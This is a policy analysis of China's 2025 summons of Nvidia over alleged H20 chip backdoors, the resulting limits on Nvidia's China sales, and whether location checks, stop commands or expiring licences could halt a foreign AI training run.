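The CAC's notice is only a few sentences long. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator made three claims:

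- Serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light.
- US lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features when exported.
- American AI experts had revealed that "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips were already mature.

The CAC then told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips it had sold in China and to submit supporting materials. The CAC did not specify which materials or describe how a backdoor in the H20 would work.

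Translations differ in how much the third claim asserts. In Geopolitechs' translation, the technology is mature, which could mean only that Nvidia would be able to add it. In Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the chips "have" mature technologies of this kind. The news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* makes a stronger claim, that experts revealed the chips can track location and shut down remotely. Many readers outside China therefore read a more definite accusation than the Chinese text may support.

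Neither source the CAC cited proves that the H20 had such features. The lawmakers' proposal was evidently the Chip Security Act. In its report on the summons, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) named the Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in May. The bill would require companies to verify where chips are, but that does not show that the chips already report their location.

The CAC did not name the American experts. It may have meant the specialists who had told Reuters in May that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. But those specialists were talking about location, and the published research on remote shutdown described locks that nobody had yet installed.

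The White House had also given Chinese officials a reason for suspicion a week earlier. Its AI Action Plan, which Geopolitechs quotes, recommended that US agencies explore using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Chinese officials could reasonably read "existing" as an admission that such features were already available. The recommendation does not mention shutting chips down.

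The H20 was an odd chip to suspect of carrying a location check. American lawmakers wanted the checks to catch chips that reached China illegally, but Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers and had permission to sell it to them. A remote shutdown feature would make more sense as a threat, because it could give Washington leverage even over chips that were in China legally.

Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty. The CAC relied on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, which let regulators summon a company when they find significant risks and require it to correct them. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia.

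A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious than a summons. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of buying them. Chinese officials had not announced a review of Nvidia when they summoned it, but customers knew that one could follow.

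### Nvidia's denial

The same evening, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody any means of remote access or control. Nvidia then published its general case against kill switches. On 22 August, Huang said that Chinese officials had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made "very clear" that the H20 had none.

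The CAC published no test results, code or technical description with its notice, and no analysis showing a remote shutdown feature in the H20 has become widely known since. Evidence for the allegation could have included a hidden command in the chip's firmware, unexplained messages leaving a server, or a chip that stopped when sent a signal from outside. China has many laboratories able to look for such evidence, and its government would have had a strong motive to publish anything they found.

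This makes it less likely that the H20 had a crude backdoor, but it cannot rule out a well-hidden one. An inspector who did not know what to look for could easily miss a circuit as small as Forzani's module for stop commands.

Even if Nvidia is right that the chips have no backdoor, its denial cannot fully reassure a government that distrusts future updates. Like the H100, the H20 presumably accepts any firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the US government might one day compel the company to write an update containing a lock, though a Chinese owner could decline to install it.

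### Trackers in the shipping boxes

Two weeks after the summons, Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. According to Reuters' two sources, who had direct knowledge of the practice, the authorities tracked only selected shipments that were under investigation and that they considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China.

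According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), US authorities hid trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, and sometimes inside the servers themselves. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, but their use on chip shipments is fairly new (Fortune, 2025).

A tracker of this kind is a separate device that does not alter the chip and cannot disable it. It shows where the box or server has gone, so a smuggler who took out the chips and abandoned the server would leave the tracker behind. A location check built around the chip's own key would instead confirm that a particular chip had responded. The hidden tracker suits a criminal investigation because it needs no help from Nvidia or the buyer, but anyone who finds it can throw it away.

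The Reuters report therefore does not support the claim about the H20, and it came too late to have prompted the summons. It does lend some weight to a broader Chinese worry, because it describes American officials secretly adding trackers to servers before delivery, and they could plant something else the same way. But the reported targets were suspected smugglers, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 to China with Washington's permission.

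### Restrictions on the H20 and other chips

China's government began discouraging H20 purchases at about the same time as the summons. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The notices most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using H20s for government or national-security work.

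The restrictions then spread to other products. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had tailored to the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

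The totals below show how Nvidia's business in China changed over this period. They cover customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, wherever they took delivery, and come from Nvidia's quarterly reports and *Segment Information* (2026), a note in its annual report. The third column covers only data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200.

| Period | All sales to customers based in China or Hong Kong | Hopper data-centre sales to China | Main change in the rules |
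|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.6 billion | Washington stops H20 sales in April |
| May–July 2025 | $4.0 billion | $50 million at most | Washington allows H20 sales again in July |
| August 2025–January 2026 | $6.0 billion over two quarters | $50 million at most by October | Beijing discourages H20 purchases |
| February–April 2026 | $4.6 billion | None | Washington licenses some H200 sales |
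| May–July 2026 | $7.9 billion | Under $0.9 billion | Beijing restricts H200 imports |

The $50 million is Nvidia's total from licensed H20 sales as of its report for the quarter to October 2025, as summarised by Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia's sales to customers based in China and Hong Kong fell from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026, while its total revenue rose by about two-thirds. Their share of revenue therefore dropped from 19% to 9%.

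The table's second column is a poor measure of how many AI chips entered China. Nvidia (2026) warns that a customer's headquarters may be far from where its products go. At least $7 billion of the revenue for May to July 2026 did not come from Hopper chips shipped to China. That $7 billion could include gaming chips or hardware for a Chinese company's data centres abroad. The revenue figure would also include a Hong Kong server maker's purchases for customers elsewhere.

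### The H200, approved but mostly not delivered

In January 2026, the US government loosened its export policy on the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and began considering applications individually, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

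Reuters also reported at the end of January that the Chinese government had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s. But in its report for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia (2026) said that it had received US licences from February onwards, had earned nothing from them, and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Three months later, Nvidia said it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed, because the Chinese government had restricted sales. It had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and orders that it no longer expected to need. Price does not seem to have been the obstacle. The chips were subject to a 25% import tariff because they had to pass through the United States for inspection, but Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of that cost on to customers.

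Sales picked up in the quarter to 25 October 2026, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. That was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter and roughly half its Hopper sales there in early 2025. If each H200 cost about as much as an H100 did in 2025, China bought about 77,000 chips. Reuters reported that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, the low end of Barnett's estimate of how many a frontier training run needs.

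On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether shipments might resume. Either government could have been responsible.

Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the H100's 2025 price the chips would be worth nearly $19 billion, almost eight times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

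### Fear of American control, or support for Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's biggest single drop in Chinese revenue, from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion, came in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, four days before the CAC summoned the company. The US ban on the H20 is the obvious cause. China's restrictions explain why sales did not recover once the ban ended.

Chinese companies do not seem to have lost interest in Nvidia's chips, so fear of a kill switch, if it mattered, probably mattered mainly to officials. In the week of the summons, Deutsche Welle relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC. Huang described Chinese demand as very strong that August, though he had an interest in saying so. The large internet companies later bought H200s when their government let them.

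Those officials may believe the United States could use the chips against China. They may also want to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given China a reason to protect its chipmakers by saying publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks.

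The timing of the restrictions cannot distinguish between these motives, because the remarks, the AI Action Plan, the summons and the notices to companies all came within a few weeks of each other. The pattern of the restrictions is more informative.

The notices of August 2025 were strictest about government and security work. This fits a fear of American control, since a shutdown or a leak would do the most harm there, but it is only slight evidence for that motive over a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. A government trying to help its chipmakers might also begin with its own agencies and state enterprises, whose purchases it can most easily direct.

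China's treatment of the H20 and H200, however, suggests that it was protecting its chipmakers more than guarding against a backdoor. Nvidia makes both chips, they belong to the same generation, and the company is subject to American law whichever one it sells, so anyone worried about a backdoor should distrust both. A government protecting its chipmakers would turn away the weaker H20, which competes with what they can already make, and let in limited numbers of the stronger H200 until they catch up. China's policy was close to this. A security official might still defend it by arguing that a few private companies could use the H200 without much danger to the state.

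The reported rule for state-funded data centres also fits protectionism better than fear of a kill switch. The government ordered chips out of projects in the early stages of construction and considered the others individually, although a kill switch would be at least as dangerous in a nearly finished site. Cost probably explains some of the difference, because replacing the chips in a nearly finished site is expensive, but officials who expected a remote shutdown would have had reason to pay.

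The most useful evidence would be what Nvidia submitted after the summons and how the CAC judged it. If Chinese engineers examined the H20 and found nothing, but the restrictions stayed in place, fear of a backdoor could hardly be the main reason for them. If the engineers found a feature like the one alleged, that would largely explain the restrictions. It would also help to know whether Beijing would admit a foreign chip with no American technology in it. Few such chips could compete with Nvidia's, so the government has not had to decide.

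On the available evidence, support for domestic chipmakers explains the details of the policy better than fear of a kill switch does. The two motives also reinforce each other, since an official worried about backdoors would support Chinese chipmakers for security reasons. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use chips that China had developed and could control.

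China may also fear American control even if the chips have no backdoor. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. The US government had already used that control openly when it cut off H20 sales in April 2025 and restored them three months later. Neither decision affected the chips that Chinese companies had already installed.

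## Could these mechanisms stop a training run abroad?

Expiring licences are the only mechanism described so far that could stop a training run against the wishes of whoever controls the building, and they would take days or weeks. A stop command would work only if it reached the chips before somebody blocked it. Location checks would not stop a run, and at a licensed site they would not show whether training had continued. No AI chip on sale today has a lock that the US government could use abroad, so a halt ordered now would depend on pressuring companies and the host state.

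### One site, three situations

Suppose a friendly but autocratic state hosts a site with 100,000 advanced American chips, all in their licensed locations. A local company operates the site, and a foreign AI company is using 80,000 of the chips for a 90-day training run. On day 30, the US government orders the run to stop under a condition in the chips' export licences. The host government values its relationship with Washington, but it has invested in the site and can give the operator orders without going to court.

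The table assumes that every chip has the lock in question and that 30-day licences expire evenly across the month.

| | Location checks alone | Stop command | Expiring licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator obeys | Confirm that the chips are still there, but not that training has stopped | Keeps the chips locked, so nobody can quietly restart the run | Make the halt last as the chips lapse over a month |
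| The host state forbids the operator to obey | Pass, or fall silent if the host cuts the connection | Works only if it arrives before the host blocks it | Leave the run short of chips after about six days |
| The host state takes over the site | Pass, if the new managers allow the checks | Fails, unless it arrived before the takeover | Leave the run short after about six days, unless the state breaks the locks |

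### Why location checks pass at a licensed site

A chip's timed, signed reply shows which chip answered and roughly where it is. Neither fact changes when the US government orders a halt, so a chip that passed the check before the order will still pass afterward, whatever it is computing, without the operator having to fake its location.

The only thing that might change is whether the chips reply at all, and neither replies nor silence would show whether training had stopped. An obedient operator might end the training job and leave the chips on, so they keep replying, or switch them off, so they go silent. A defiant operator could let the chips keep replying while it trains, or disconnect the site and train in private.

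If chips stopped responding to checks, officials would at least have a reason to investigate, though perhaps not immediately. Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered, Commerce could require companies to report chips that had failed their checks, but it would have to take into account a "reasonable time" for the companies to verify or repair the mechanism. In the meantime, a host state that had cut the connection could blame a network fault.

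To learn whether training had stopped, officials would need evidence of how the operator was using the chips. The power readings in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might provide some while the operator stayed enrolled. Avellar and Grunewald also propose "compute provisioning audits", which check how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to its customers. A customer with 80,000 chips would be easy to identify if the records were accurate. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and export officials do not use them yet.

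### If the operator obeys

For an operator that wants to obey, a lock would make the halt harder to reverse but not much faster, because the operator can already end the job in minutes with its own software. If the operator let a stop command through, the chips would stay locked until someone with the right key released them. A new manager, or a host government that had changed its mind, could not restart the run without that key.

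Expiring licences would have a similar effect, but more slowly and less precisely. Because chips of the same kind are interchangeable, if the US government kept renewing licences for the 20,000 chips that were not part of the run, the operator could move the run to them and continue at about a quarter of the speed. To prevent this, it would have to let every licence lapse, including those of customers unconnected to the run. Otherwise it would have to trust the operator or use a more selective design such as FlexHEG, which could block large training jobs while allowing other work.

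Locking the chips at the original site would not stop the AI company from taking its latest checkpoint to rented chips in another country.

### If the host state forbids the operator to obey

The host government might threaten the operator's managers with prison if they stop the run. Employees who live in the country could not safely ignore such a threat, even if the company's owners would rather stay on good terms with the US government.

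The effect of a stop command would then depend on which government moved first. If the command reached the chips before the host reacted, they would lock, and the host could unlock them only with the key or a way to break the lock. If the host acted first, it could disconnect the site within minutes. The US government would therefore do best to send the command without warning, which would leave no time to ask for the host's consent or for the site's other customers to save their work. A host government that understood this might disconnect its sites at the first sign of a dispute.

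Expiring licences avoid this race because the operator simply stops receiving new ones. Nobody at the site has to disobey the host state, and the host cannot force the operator to produce a signature that only the US government can make. The host could have the operator stockpile licences in advance, but Petrie's design limits this by requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

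The run might fail before the sixth day if the operator planned badly. With 30-day licences, 3,333 chips would stop each day, or one every 26 seconds. Most large training systems need every chip to work at once, so one failure interrupts the whole run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that restarting after a failure at this scale took Meta up to ten minutes, so a run that lost a chip every 26 seconds would never be able to restart.

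However, the operator would know when each licence expired, so it could remove each day's expiring chips together and restart once a day. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that divides the chips into groups and, while one group recovers, keeps the others training. They designed it for faulty hardware, but a similar method could help an operator keep training on a shrinking number of licensed chips.

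An order that came late in the run might therefore fail. If the operator lost no time in rearranging the work, it could still complete this much of the run:

days of training still possible = (licence length ÷ 2) × (chips installed ÷ chips needed)

With 30-day licences, the operator could complete just under 19 more days of training. The run in the example has 60 days left, so it would not finish, but a run with two weeks left could. With 7-day licences, the operator could complete only about four more days. With 90-day licences, it could complete 56, almost enough to finish the run in the example.

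### If the host state takes over the site

The host government could go further and replace the managers with its own people. The chips would still be in the licensed building, so they would pass location checks if the new managers allowed the checks to continue. Avellar and Grunewald treat the user's identity as separate from location. Their main method for checking identity is closer research into a customer's ownership and connections, which is done before a sale and does not provide continuous monitoring.

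A government that planned a takeover would probably disconnect the site first, so a stop command would fail unless the United States had already sent it. Licences would still expire on schedule, but the host state could now openly try to break the locks. To save the run, it would probably need a firmware flaw that let it unlock all the chips at once.

The new managers would also need engineers who could keep the run going. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Meta's software handled many failures automatically, but when faulty hardware silently corrupted calculations, finding the cause took several hours to several days. If the AI company withdrew its staff, the run could falter even without a lock. But a state that had hosted the site for years might have enough engineers of its own, and it would also have the checkpoints.

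### What the host state could do

A host state has several ways to resist a halt. The timings below are rough judgements, because nobody has tried to enforce such a halt.

| Action | What it defeats | How quickly | What it does not defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the site from outside networks | Location checks, remote monitoring, and stop commands that have not yet arrived | Within minutes | Expiring licences |
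| Refusing updates | Locks that would arrive as new firmware | At once | Locks already in the chips |
| Refusing inspectors | On-site audits, return requests and searches for tampering | At once | Timing checks and expiring licences |
| Seizing the equipment | Orders to the operator, and promises it made in return for its licences | Within hours or days | Expiring licences, until someone breaks the locks |
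| Stockpiling unlocked chips and spare parts | Every kind of lock, and a cut-off of spares | Only with months or years of preparation | Orders to an American AI company |
| Retaliating | No mechanism directly, but it may deter the US government from using one | Before or after the order | Any mechanism already in operation |

Isolation would do little harm to a training run whose data, chips and engineers were all on site. It would do more harm if the AI company's staff worked from abroad, or if the operator rented the other 20,000 chips to customers who connect over the internet. The host could avoid much of this harm by blocking only the landmark servers and Nvidia's monitoring service.

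The host could defeat any plan to install locks after a dispute had begun by refusing updates. The locks would have to be in the chips before they were sold, or the chips would have to stop working unless they received regular updates. Refusing inspectors would leave the locks working at first, but would give the host's engineers time to try to bypass them unobserved.

The host's most complete answer to locks is to stockpile unlocked chips before the order to halt. Aarne and Petrie list large stocks of such chips among the main ways around their own FlexHEG scheme, and propose that an international body keep a register of them. They point out that these stocks do not matter if the aim is only to stop a particular company from misusing particular chips. But a halt is usually meant to prevent anyone from finishing the model, and a state that had enough unlocked chips, or could borrow some from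 a neighbour, could load the checkpoint onto them and continue training.

Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation would deter states from openly attacking chip locks. But a host state can retaliate too, by taking over other American-owned data centres, withdrawing investments from the United States, or buying Chinese chips in future. In 2023, China barred the American supplier Micron from part of its market after a cybersecurity review that took only seven weeks. A smaller state could do less harm, but even modest retaliation might discourage an American president from halting a run if experts disagreed about how dangerous it was.

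### Chips that are already in place

A rule that required locks only in new chips would leave every chip already sold unlocked. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every D months and that no chips retire. After t months, the stock has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), but the unlocked part is the same size as on the day the rule began. The locked share is therefore:

locked share = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

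Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. In 2025 it roughly tripled, a doubling time of seven and a half months. More recent data suggest a slower pace. According to an analysis of 29 October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

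The nine-month figure measures new sales, not the stock. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, so nine months is the better guide to the next few years. Epoch AI also finds some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, though it is not statistically significant.

| Time since locks became compulsory | Locked share if the stock doubles every 9 months | Locked share if it doubles every 7 months |
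|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 26% |
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 1 year | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 84% | 91% |
| 3 years | 94% | 97% |

Most of the world's AI computing power would be in locked chips within a year, but these shares are averages, and the US government would be trying to stop a run at a particular site. If the 100,000 chips in the example were installed before the rule began, none of them would have a lock, however many locked chips the rest of the world bought. If the operator then added 100,000 locked chips, the older, unlocked half of the site could still complete the whole run.

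There are already enough unlocked chips for many such runs. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million Nvidia H100 and H200 chips sold by the end of 2024, enough for 36 sites the size of the one in the example. Nvidia has sold many more chips since.

If the stock of unlocked chips doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold with each year of delay and more than sixfold in two years. CNAS estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to make such locks secure enough. The Chip Security Act would not start that work, because it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches.

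Older chips will gradually matter less as frontier runs grow and worn-out chips are retired. The formula leaves out retirements, so it slightly understates the locked share. Better training methods keep older chips relevant for longer, because they let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. Locks could within a few years help a government that wanted to halt only the world's largest runs, but a government that wanted to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability would have to worry about old chips for much longer.

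A firmware update could add a lock to some older chips, but the owners most likely to defy a halt would also be the most likely to refuse the update.

### Orders to American companies

The US government can already apply some pressure without a lock on the chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

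The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

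Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It removed access for all users, including Americans, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The models stayed offline for 18 days. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

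Ninety minutes is far shorter than the six days that 30-day licences would take. If the AI company in the example were American, a similar order could withdraw its engineers and their remote access on the first day. The host state could not prevent that by isolating the site, and would have to find other people to continue the run. It could still keep the chips and the checkpoints, so the order would work best if the company could delete or encrypt its files before leaving.

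The June case is only a partial precedent for a halt, because the letter cut off access to finished models and did not stop any training. Export controls apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, but a company can train a model without releasing it to anyone. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything even when its model answers a prompt from abroad. A company might use similar grounds to challenge an order to stop training, although it would probably have to comply while the courts decided.

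The AI company in the example is foreign, so it would have less reason to obey. Commerce could instead write to the companies that supply the site, above all Nvidia, and tell them to stop sending chips, parts, software or technical help. This would take effect quickly for suppliers, but it would take longer to affect the site.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The BIS rule on renting chips does not require a lock either. It could apply to the run in the example if, for instance, the AI company or its parent were based in China.

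The run's 100,000 H100s have about 130 times the computing power at which the rule begins to apply. The operator could not avoid the rule by spreading the work among several buildings, because it counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster. Foreign-made servers that contain the chips are also covered, although BIS normally exempts foreign products with only a little American content.

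Even then, the rule would probably be too slow to stop the run. Existing sites have 90 days to obtain a licence, which is as long as the entire run. The stated consequence of continuing without one is that they will "face future export restrictions". An operator that later took on a Chinese customer without a licence would break the law immediately, but its chips would keep working while BIS investigated.

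The rule would also apply if the host state took over the site and began supplying a Chinese company, but not if it used the chips itself or rented them to a European company. BIS would need a broader rule or a specific licence condition to cover those last two cases.

The November rule weakens the American position in one respect. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing that the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. The repeal removes the export classification for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a model. That classification might have helped the government claim authority over a checkpoint moved from the site to another country. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

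### Cutting off spares and new chips

The US government could also order Nvidia and American server makers to stop supplying replacement parts. Chips fail, so a site without spares would have fewer working chips over time. In the example, the site could lose 20,000 chips before it had fewer than the 80,000 the run needs.

At the lowest published rate, the 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing centre, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, and only about 110 during a 90-day run. Losing 20,000 would take about 44 years.

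That rate is probably too low for a busy training site. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that the same centre's A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s, which were still new, only about 20% of the time. A frontier run keeps its chips almost fully occupied for months.

IBM has reported much higher failure rates from its own AI systems, at 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE*, a 2026 paper on recovering from hardware failures. If the chips in the example failed at those rates and nobody could repair them, the site would fall below 80,000 chips after four to eleven months. The run has only two months left, and in that time the site would lose 4% to 10% of its chips, well within its margin.

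Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes is far higher, at about 4,800 over the two months that remain, but it counts interruptions to training, most of which do not destroy a chip. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 78% of interruptions to hardware and the rest to causes such as software bugs and maintenance. A single bad machine can also interrupt a run many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

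Other developers have found that many failures need no new parts. Restarting the job on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, according to *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could fix 73% of failures, and some of the rest needed only a hardware reset.

Even if each of the 80 daily failures permanently removed one chip, the site would take 250 days to lose 20,000. If each failure instead put a whole eight-chip server out of use and the staff salvaged nothing from it, the site would run short in about a month, soon enough to matter. But engineers could move working chips from broken servers into others, and a host state that expected trouble could buy spare parts in advance.

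Cutting off spares would therefore do more to limit the site's later use than to stop the current run. Refusing to sell the host any new chips would be a stronger threat. If world computing power doubles every nine months, a site stuck at 100,000 chips would have only 40% of its original share after a year and 16% after two. The threat could persuade a government that hopes to make its country a centre for AI to obey the order, but would be much less persuasive to one that cared mainly about finishing the model it was already training.

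## Would foreign buyers still want the chips?

Most foreign buyers would probably accept chips that report their location, because they have few good alternatives. A lock that let Washington disable the chips would worry them more, and could lead governments to look for other suppliers even while they kept buying American chips. The evidence is indirect, because no company has sold an AI chip that the US government can switch off. If buyers went elsewhere, the US could not use its locks on their new chips, and a threat to cut off supplies works only on a country that still wants American chips.

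### Two predictions about demand

American industry groups predict that tracking would drive customers away. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), which represents 80 companies, told congressional leaders that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free". Allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese chips they might consider more private. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Flynn repeats the council's warning that the act would push natural customers of American technology toward other suppliers.

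The chipmakers' association, SIA (2026), fears that rushing unproven features into law would undermine trust in American chips. TechNet, another technology association, expects countries to require more data to stay within their borders if they think Washington is extending its authority over foreign-run data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more measured warning that chip controls could erode trust if the government introduces them too early or designs them badly.

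The bill's sponsors predict the opposite. Senator Tom Cotton's office reports in *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026) that the two lawmakers told the Commerce Secretary in March 2026 that new ways of preventing diversion would "open new markets" for American companies. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that location checks would let BIS approve more sales at less risk. Without them, the paper says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling.

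Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made the same case to congressional leaders in June 2026. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, citing NBC News, reports that they expected buyers and sellers to be more confident that they were following the rules. They argued that this would lead to more sales, larger deals and access to more countries. Supporters of the bill gave Malaysia and Indonesia as examples. At least three of the six acknowledged that they stood to sell more of their own technology.

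Neither side has sales figures to support its prediction, and both could be right about different buyers. A company in Japan, which can already import American chips fairly easily, would gain little from location checks and would be inconvenienced by them. A company in Malaysia, which now needs a licence, could gain a great deal if the checks helped it get one. The second prediction therefore depends on BIS approving more exports in return, which the bill doesn't require.

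Both predictions are also about tracking. A lock might similarly lead Washington to approve sales to riskier buyers, but those buyers would have to accept that they might lose the use of their chips, a much bigger concession than reporting the chips' location.

### Buyers in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has been the closest thing to a test of these predictions. Its data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data-centre and cloud investments came to RM123.5 billion, or roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

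American chips then became harder to get. By July, Nvidia had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's tracking condition for cloud partners in the region and the new BIS licence requirement followed in November.

The complaints have mostly been about lost business. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction as "It will definitely hurt business", but this was about Nvidia's demand that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. On 13 November, bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

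Nvidia then told partners, including Dell and Super Micro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider cited in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Many data centres in the region rely on Chinese customers, so the November rule threatens their income as well as their supply of chips. These disruptions make it impossible to isolate the effect of tracking on demand.

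Malaysia's government chose to cooperate with the American restrictions. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the restrictions, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it did, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). A country that depends on future chip deliveries has a strong reason to obey. But Washington was asking Malaysian companies to turn away certain customers, which is easier for a government to accept than an order to stop a training run it had chosen to host.

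In September, before the new rule, Malaysia was also considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project, despite an American warning about them, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Sixteen months earlier, a deputy minister had announced a plan to use Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks within a day. The government's interest therefore began well before Nvidia's tracking requirement. The project is also small. Its whole budget would buy about 16,000 chips at the H100's 2025 price, far fewer than a frontier training run might need.

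One seller's reaction to Nvidia's requirement gives some support to the bill's sponsors. Rudometkin, who sells servers, was willing to promise to use Fleet Intelligence, though he told Martin that the American rules were "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region". Because he doesn't run the servers himself, the promise would burden him less than it would an operator.

### Buyers in the Gulf, India and Europe

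Gulf companies have accepted tougher conditions than these. G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies wanted the chips enough to accept close American supervision, though the announcement did not mention remote disablement.

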